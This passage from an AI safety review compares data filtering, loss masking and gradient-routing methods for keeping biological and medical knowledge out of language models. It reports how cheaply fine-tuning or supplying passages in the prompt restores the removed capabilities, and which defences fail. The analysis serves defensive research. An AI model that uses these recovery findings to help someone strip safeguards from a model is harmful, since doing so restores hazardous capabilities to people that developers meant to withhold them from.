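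A second possible cause is that the placeholder model still has to learn to use medical words as context for predicting other words. This could take a while, because a word that makes up one token in 100,000 appears only about once every two or three retraining steps. But long medical terms usually break into shorter tokens that also occur in ordinary words, which should reduce this disadvantage.

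The third explanation is that the placeholder model has learned to handle text with gaps. In its training data, gaps marked where medical content had been removed, and the model learned to predict harmless words from what was left. PubMed papers contain no gaps, so some of its retraining may go into adjusting to complete text. This would slow the placeholder model's recovery even if the masked model had kept no more medical knowledge.

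Researchers could test the first explanation by training masked and placeholder models with several classifiers of different quality, then retraining all the models. If missed tokens account for the gap, it should shrink as the classifier misses fewer tokens. If the gap stays the same, the masked text must matter in some other way. Rathi and Radford trained masked models at several classifier thresholds, but they compared these models only on their loss before retraining.

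The missed-token explanation matters to developers mainly because it changes the remedy. If it is right, a better classifier would bring masking closer to removal. Any knowledge the model stored from masked text, however, would remain even with perfect labels.

### Labelling errors and late starts

Rathi and Radford tested how much labelling errors matter by adding more of them. They took the labels from their best classifier and flipped each one with probability $r$, so that some medical tokens became targets and some harmless ones did not. If the classifier's original accuracy is $a$, the new error rate is

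$$1 - a(1-r) - r(1-a)$$

With $a = 0.89$, the error rate starts at 11%, and flipping a tenth of the labels raises it to about 19%. In models with up to 521 million parameters, even small increases in the error rate made filtering much less effective, but further increases did less damage once the rate was high.

Marosi and Antal's work suggests why the first errors are so costly. They masked a fixed share of the targets for one skill, leaving every token in the text as context. For a chess skill, the odds that the model gave a good answer followed a simple rule:

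$$\text{odds}(f) = f \cdot \text{odds}(1) + (1-f)\cdot\text{odds}(0)$$

Here $f$ is the share of the skill's targets that the model still trains on. An ordinary model has $f = 1$ and a fully masked one has $f = 0$. The models being compared must predict everything else equally well.

If a classifier misses a tenth of the targets, $f$ is 0.1. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an ordinary model has odds of 20 to 1 (about 95%) on some question, and a fully masked model has odds of 1 to 2 (33%). Under the rule, a model with a tenth of the targets left unmasked has odds of 2.45 to 1 (about 71%), so it recovers most of the ability from a tenth of the training signal.

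The rule was very accurate for the chess skill and fairly accurate for a 7-billion-parameter model that learned countries' capitals from web text. It did much worse on several other skills unless the researchers fitted extra parameters. Nobody has tested it on medicine, so it is more useful for explaining the pattern than for predicting the effect of a particular classifier.

Lowering the classifier's threshold makes it miss less text but raises more false alarms. When Rathi and Radford masked a larger share of tokens, the larger models came closer to the goal of predicting medicine badly and everything else well, but performance fell somewhat on all subjects. False alarms should do less harm under masking than under removal, because the model can still use a wrongly masked word as context. Masking may therefore work better with an aggressive classifier than removal does, which would partly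 offset its weakness to missed text. The paper doesn't compare the two methods in this respect.

Roland and colleagues also found that filtering worked much less well when they labelled only part of the data. Partial labelling weakened their own method far less. That method trains a small separate module on each restricted subject and then removes the module. The module can absorb some knowledge from unlabelled text, whereas a filter or a mask can act only on labelled text.

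The timing of masking matters as much as labelling. When Rathi and Radford began masking 40% of the way through training instead of at the start, the mask was about ten times less effective, as measured by the compute slowdown. By then the model had already learned a good deal of medicine, which masking doesn't remove.

This is bad news for developers who hope to add a mask near the end of training, when they have a better classifier or a clearer idea of the risks. It also limits what we can learn from experiments that apply masking to a finished model. Rathi and Radford didn't report how much retraining the late-start models needed, but we expect they would also need less, since they have real medical knowledge to recover.

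### A skill with perfect labels

Marosi and Antal's chess experiments avoid the problem of missed tokens because the rules of chess determine exactly which moves belong to the skill. Their models read games as lists of moves and learned to predict the next move. When a player's king is under attack, or in check, the next move must end the attack. Marosi and Antal masked every reply to a check, about 7% of positions, but the models could still read those replies when predicting later moves.

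The masked models hadn't learned that a player in check must respond to it. When the king was in check, a masked model with 64 million parameters put about half of its probability on moves that would have been legal if the king were safe. An ordinary model put 2% on such moves. But among the legal replies, the masked model's most probable move matched the player's move 64% of the time, compared with 68% for the ordinary model and 30% for guessing.

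The masked model thus had most of what it needed to choose a good reply, although it would have scored poorly on a simple test of handling checks. The researchers then removed the mask and continued training. After a million tokens, less than 1% of what a new model would need to learn the skill, the model had shifted a third of its probability away from moves that ignored the check. Its ranking of the legal replies didn't change, which suggests that retraining had taught it when to use a skill it largely had already.

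Several chess models reached a good level with at most 0.1% to 0.8% of the tokens that a new model needed, or 3% to 7.5% if we include a short warm-up before the masked moves returned. These percentages overstate the savings from having read the masked moves, because a new model also has to learn chess. A better comparison would be with a model that knows chess but has never read a reply to a check.

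To test whether the masked models learned any new rule quickly, Marosi and Antal invented a false rule by consistently swapping the labels of the correct replies. A new model learned the true and false rules equally fast, but the masked models needed between 2.4 and 16 times as many tokens to learn the false rule as the true one. Their advantage was therefore specific to real chess. Tokens that the mask missed can't explain it, because the masking labels were exact.

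The advantage may have come from reading the masked replies or from learning the rest of the game, and another experiment suggests the latter. Marosi and Antal trained models only on games in which no check ever occurred, so these models had never read a reply to one. At the first check of a new game, they ranked the player's actual move first among the legal replies 65% to 68% of the time, compared with 68% to 71% for ordinary models. Reading masked replies was therefore not necessary for this part of the skill.

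These models could also learn from very few examples. Training a model with 9.7 million parameters on about 3,000 replies to knight checks raised its probability of replying legally to such checks from 57% to 90%. A knight's check can't be blocked, so the examples included no blocks. In positions where blocking was the only legal reply, the probability of a legal reply fell slightly, from 39% to 35%. It rose to 89% only when the training examples included blocks.

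The models inferred much of the skill from general chess, but they needed examples of the right kind to learn some parts of it. Dangerous knowledge probably divides similarly. A model that is good at chemistry may be able to work out much of a dangerous procedure, whatever the developer masks or filters. An arbitrary detail that nothing else in the data implies should be much harder to regain, unless the retraining text supplies it.

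In a rough comparison from chess, removing whole games that contained a check delayed the skill by 78% to 87% as much as masking replies to the same extent. Masking therefore held the model back somewhat more than document filtering, as in Rathi and Radford's experiment. But this comparison only measures how late the skill appeared during training. The key missing result is how much retraining a masked chess model needs compared with one that has never read a check.

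Test scores before retraining were a poor guide to how much retraining a model needed to recover a skill. Marosi and Antal studied 207 retraining runs that began with models scoring near the bottom of the scale in chess, web text and strings that describe molecules. When they compared pairs of runs in the same domain, the starting score identified the run that needed less retraining 53% of the time, barely better than chance. A measure based on how well an ordinary model at the same stage of training performs the skill was right 85% of the time. In one of the molecule models, the correct symbol for closing a ring had a probability of 0.04% before the mask was removed and 36% two training steps later.

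As the models improved at everything else, masked skills took relatively less training to regain, but the masked models also fell further behind ordinary ones before retraining. Early in chess training, a fully masked model's odds of a legal reply were about 13% of an ordinary model's, and later they were about 1.4%. Rathi and Radford found the same two trends in medicine, where larger filtered models showed a greater compute slowdown but needed a smaller share of their original training to undo it. A developer who tested only the finished model would see masking become more effective with scale and miss that an attacker would need relatively less training to reverse it.

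## How long filtered models resist retraining

Filtered models are the closest available comparison for a masked model that has retained nothing from the harmful text. They resist retraining for longer than models whose developers suppressed the knowledge after training, but an attack still takes little computing power. The amount of text an attacker needs is much less certain, ranging from about 100,000 tokens in one study of language models to more than 300 million in another.

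### Biology questions after 300 million tokens

The filtered language models that O'Brien and colleagues attacked seem to be the largest with a matching unfiltered model for comparison. They have 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then 50 billion tokens of a mix with more science and instructions. The strong filter used only a blocklist of about 6,000 terms. The weak filter used the same blocklist on the web text, but in the second stage it sent flagged documents to a classifier, which cleared about half of them for training.

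O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP's biology questions, many of which can be answered without knowing the biology. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, and three other models all got the same 405 questions right from the options alone. The researchers therefore also reported scores on the 868 remaining questions and on a "cloze" version, in which the model evaluates each option separately and its answer is the one it assigns the highest probability.

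| Model | All questions | Hard-to-guess questions | Cloze version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered baseline | 52.8% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 34.7% | 24.4% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 33.9% | 26.8% |

Random guessing scores 25%, so the filtered models showed essentially no knowledge on the cloze version. They did better when they could compare the options, probably because some wrong answers are easy to rule out. Extra practice with multiple-choice questions raised the scores of the baseline and the weakly filtered model by about two percentage points each, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain the gap between them. The weak filter had almost no effect on general knowledge.

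The researchers then fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens, two passes over the kind of research papers that the questions came from. The filtered models improved but, according to O'Brien and colleagues, remained noticeably worse than the baseline. The paper shows the later scores only as curves, so it is hard to say how much of the gap closed. Models protected by circuit breaking started with scores similar to the filtered models' but returned to the baseline's level after a little fine-tuning.

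Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles also undid circuit breaking, but it left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged. This is good evidence that the filtered models lacked the knowledge, since ordinary articles teach few of the answers. The same fine-tuning could also test masking with little compute. If a masked model improved and a filtered one did not, the masked model had probably stored some of the knowledge.

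In the same paper, O'Brien and colleagues added false biology to the training data of some filtered models, hoping to make the true facts harder to learn, but this often raised the models' scores on the biology tests. They suspect that the false text made the models familiar enough with biological concepts to guess better. Masked text might have the same effect, so a masked model could outscore a filtered one on these questions without having learned any more facts.

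### When the prompt contains the answer

Filtering offers little protection once someone puts the missing information in the prompt. On the 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts, the filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract. When the abstract was in the prompt, they scored nearly as well as the baseline. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the small remaining gap exists because the baseline has background knowledge that may help it use the abstract.

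Circuit breaking stopped models from using the abstracts, even when the abstracts contained the answer. But no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with the abstracts. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) counts filtering among the most durable defences, but cites models' use of supplied information as a reason not to rely on filtering alone.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right passage could read it themselves, so the model may add little. That seems right for looking up a fact, but it is less reassuring when the passage is highly technical and the reader needs help to understand or apply it.

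Masked training might make a model better at using such passages than filtering does, because only masked training gives the model practice reading about the forbidden subject. When given the abstract, we therefore expect a masked model to score at least as well as a filtered one, and perhaps to match the baseline.

Nobody seems to have tested this inference. The effect could also be small, because the filtered models already did nearly as well as the baseline. Questions that require combining several statements from a passage would leave more room for a difference.

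Whether a developer should want this ability depends on who controls the model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company running its own model could give only trusted users access to a database of sensitive information. A model that understands such information when it appears in the prompt would suit that arrangement. But if the developer releases the weights, anyone can put sensitive passages in the prompt.

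### Confining a subject to removable weights

Selective Gradient Masking, the method that Shilov and colleagues compared with filtering, reserves a small part of every layer for the forget domain. In their main experiment, this was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 units in the layer's other main component. With plain gradient descent, a training step on forget-domain text would be

$$\theta_{\text{reserved}} \leftarrow \theta_{\text{reserved}} - \eta \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \theta_{\text{reserved}}}, \qquad \theta_{\text{rest}} \leftarrow \theta_{\text{rest}}$$

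where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The whole network helps to predict the text, but only the reserved weights learn from it. On a sample of harmless text, the researchers switch the reserved part off so that the rest learns to work without it. All other text trains the whole network normally. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

Under loss masking, harmless words still train the weights that process the forbidden ones. Selective Gradient Masking prevents this because flagged documents don't change any of the weights that remain in the final model.

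Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, with biology as the domain to be forgotten. One filter removed only biology articles, and a stricter one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. They then retrained each model on an equal mix of biology and other articles until its loss on biology matched that of an ordinary model.

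| Model | Steps to parity | Biology tokens to parity |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 350 | 92 million |

The RMU model had learned biology, and later training had only suppressed that knowledge. It recovered with 86% less biology text than the strictly filtered model needed. The weakly filtered model, which had learned medicine and chemistry normally, needed only about 8% less. Knowing related subjects therefore helped little, at least in a model this small.

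A model trained with Selective Gradient Masking processed the forbidden articles throughout training, yet took as long to retrain as a model that had never seen them. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a model to process such text during training. The important factor seems to be which weights the text can change. But when the researchers controlled for the model's slightly weaker general ability, the later part of its retraining looked like that of the weakly filtered model.

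The method is also less affected by missed labels. In a smaller experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the domain to be forgotten. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. The surviving weights learned as much from it as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% as many.

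This seems to happen because the reserved weights already specialise in Spanish, so training on unlabelled Spanish also changes mostly those weights. The leakage also shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. Masking provides no comparable protection against missed tokens.

### Filters on protein models

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, studied models that process proteins instead of text. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and these models learn by filling in the ones that researchers have hidden. (Confusingly, this is called masked language modelling, although the hidden parts are the targets. Loss masking does the reverse.)

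The study compared models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, trained with and without viral proteins in the data. The strictest filter also removed proteins from other organisms that are closely related to viral ones, bringing the total removed to 4.8% of the entries. Filtering hardly changed how well the models predicted non-viral proteins, but it made them worse at predicting viral ones, especially at the larger sizes.

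Retraining on the removed proteins restored almost all of the lost performance at every size. For the largest model, this took an estimated 12 to 20 hours on one high-end graphics processor, at a cost of 47 to 79 US dollars. The cost rose with model size, and Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a real obstacle for much larger models. But each model was trained only once, so the differences between sizes are somewhat uncertain.

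Some of the ability also returned without any viral data. After researchers fine-tuned the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, it closed 63% of its gap in predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, compared with an unfiltered model that had not had this training. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, unrelated text had no effect on biology scores. The results probably differ because judging mutations is partly a general skill, while many of the biology questions ask for particular facts. The protein recovery also looks smaller when both models get the same extra training, because the unfiltered model improved too and stayed clearly ahead.

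### What counts as recovery

The amount of retraining varies greatly between studies, mostly because their targets differ. The table shows the largest filtered model in each study, with the retraining data also given as a share of the model's original training data. The figure for protein models is converted from the compute that Maiwald and colleagues report for one group of viral proteins.

| Study | Parameters | Target | Forget-domain tokens needed | Share of original training |
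|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | Loss on medical papers | 0.10 million | 0.0005% |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Loss on Wikipedia biology | 85 to 92 million | 2.3% to 2.5% |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Biology questions | More than 305 million | More than 0.055% |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Loss on viral proteins | About 0.8 to 1.3 billion | 0.25% to 0.4% |

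Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model could match its baseline largely by learning how medical papers are written. Shilov and colleagues' baseline had trained on the same kind of biology articles used in the test, so a filtered model could match it only by learning much of the same content. This took about two thirds as much biology text as the original training data contained. O'Brien and colleagues set an even harder target, because a model can learn to predict papers long before it can answer questions about them.

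The advantage of filtering over later suppression also varies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites O'Brien and colleagues' finding that their filtered models were over ten times as resistant to retraining as models with post-training defences. Shilov and colleagues found a sevenfold advantage, while Rathi and Radford's model trained on document-filtered data needed only 1.5 times as much retraining as one treated with RMU. The *Singapore Consensus* adds that nobody yet understands which types of capability can be effectively filtered.

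A masked model therefore has no fixed number of tokens to beat, only the result of a filtered model on the same test.

### Whether larger models resist for longer

Rathi and Radford found that larger filtered models need proportionally less fine-tuning to recover. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models need proportionally more, and they note the contradiction. Much of the disagreement comes from how each study chose the amount of original training.

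Suppose a model with $N$ parameters trains on $D$ tokens and later needs $T$ tokens to recover. Training costs roughly $6N$ arithmetic operations per token, so the fine-tuning takes this share of the original compute:

$$\frac{6NT}{6ND} = \frac{T}{D}$$

Rathi and Radford gave larger models proportionally more data, so the share falls unless $T$ grows at least as fast as model size. Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on about 315 billion tokens, so the share rises whenever $T$ does.

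The next table converts their compute figures to tokens. Its last column shows the share if the original training had used 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a compute budget and close to what Rathi and Radford used.

| Parameters | Tokens to recover | Share of 315 billion tokens | Share at 20 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.26 to 0.39 billion | 0.08% to 0.12% | 9% to 13% |
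| 650 million | 0.9 to 1.05 billion | 0.29% to 0.33% | 7% to 8% |
| 3 billion | 0.8 to 1.3 billion | 0.25% to 0.42% | 1.3% to 2.2% |

In the same retraining runs, the share rises on one measure and falls on the other. The last column is only an illustration, since models trained on so much less data would have had less to recover. The ranges for the two largest models overlap, so it isn't clear that the number of tokens kept rising after 650 million parameters. Total compute did keep rising, because the larger model needs about four times as much compute to process each token.

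Maiwald and colleagues had expected larger models to need fewer tokens, because they learn faster. The larger models did improve more with each step, but filtering had also left them further behind their unfiltered counterparts.

In Glarou and Jaggi's filtered text models, the effect of model size depends heavily on the measure. As models grew from 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters, the number of tokens needed for retraining fell slightly, from 0.13 million to 0.10 million. The compute needed rose about sevenfold, while retraining as a share of the original training fell about twelvefold. The fall in tokens is smaller than one training step, so it may not be real. But the token count clearly didn't rise as it did in the protein models, so the choice of measure doesn't explain the whole disagreement.

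Roland and colleagues retrained every model on the same half a million tokens of text and found that larger filtered models, up to 5 billion parameters, recovered less of the missing ability. They expected this, because a fixed sample becomes a smaller share of the training data as models grow. By a rough calculation, the sample equals about a fifth of the text that the smallest baseline was trained on for each removed subject, but only 0.2% of the text for the largest. They trained the models with 2 and 5 billion parameters only once. Some attackers do have a fixed amount of text, however, and against them the larger filtered models resisted retraining better.

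The most useful measure of resistance depends on which resource an attacker lacks. Compute is unlikely to be the problem at these sizes, since Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of O'Brien and colleagues' full fine-tuning runs, on all 305 million tokens, would cost about $50.

Good text for retraining a filtered model may be much harder to get. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make, and suspect that truly dangerous material would take more expertise to assemble. Protein sequences are mostly public, so filtering protein data gives less protection against retraining.

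For masked models, the number of tokens needed for retraining is more informative than the share of the original compute it uses. If exposure to masked text halves the amount of specialist text an attacker has to find, that could matter a great deal, even if retraining would have taken little compute either way.
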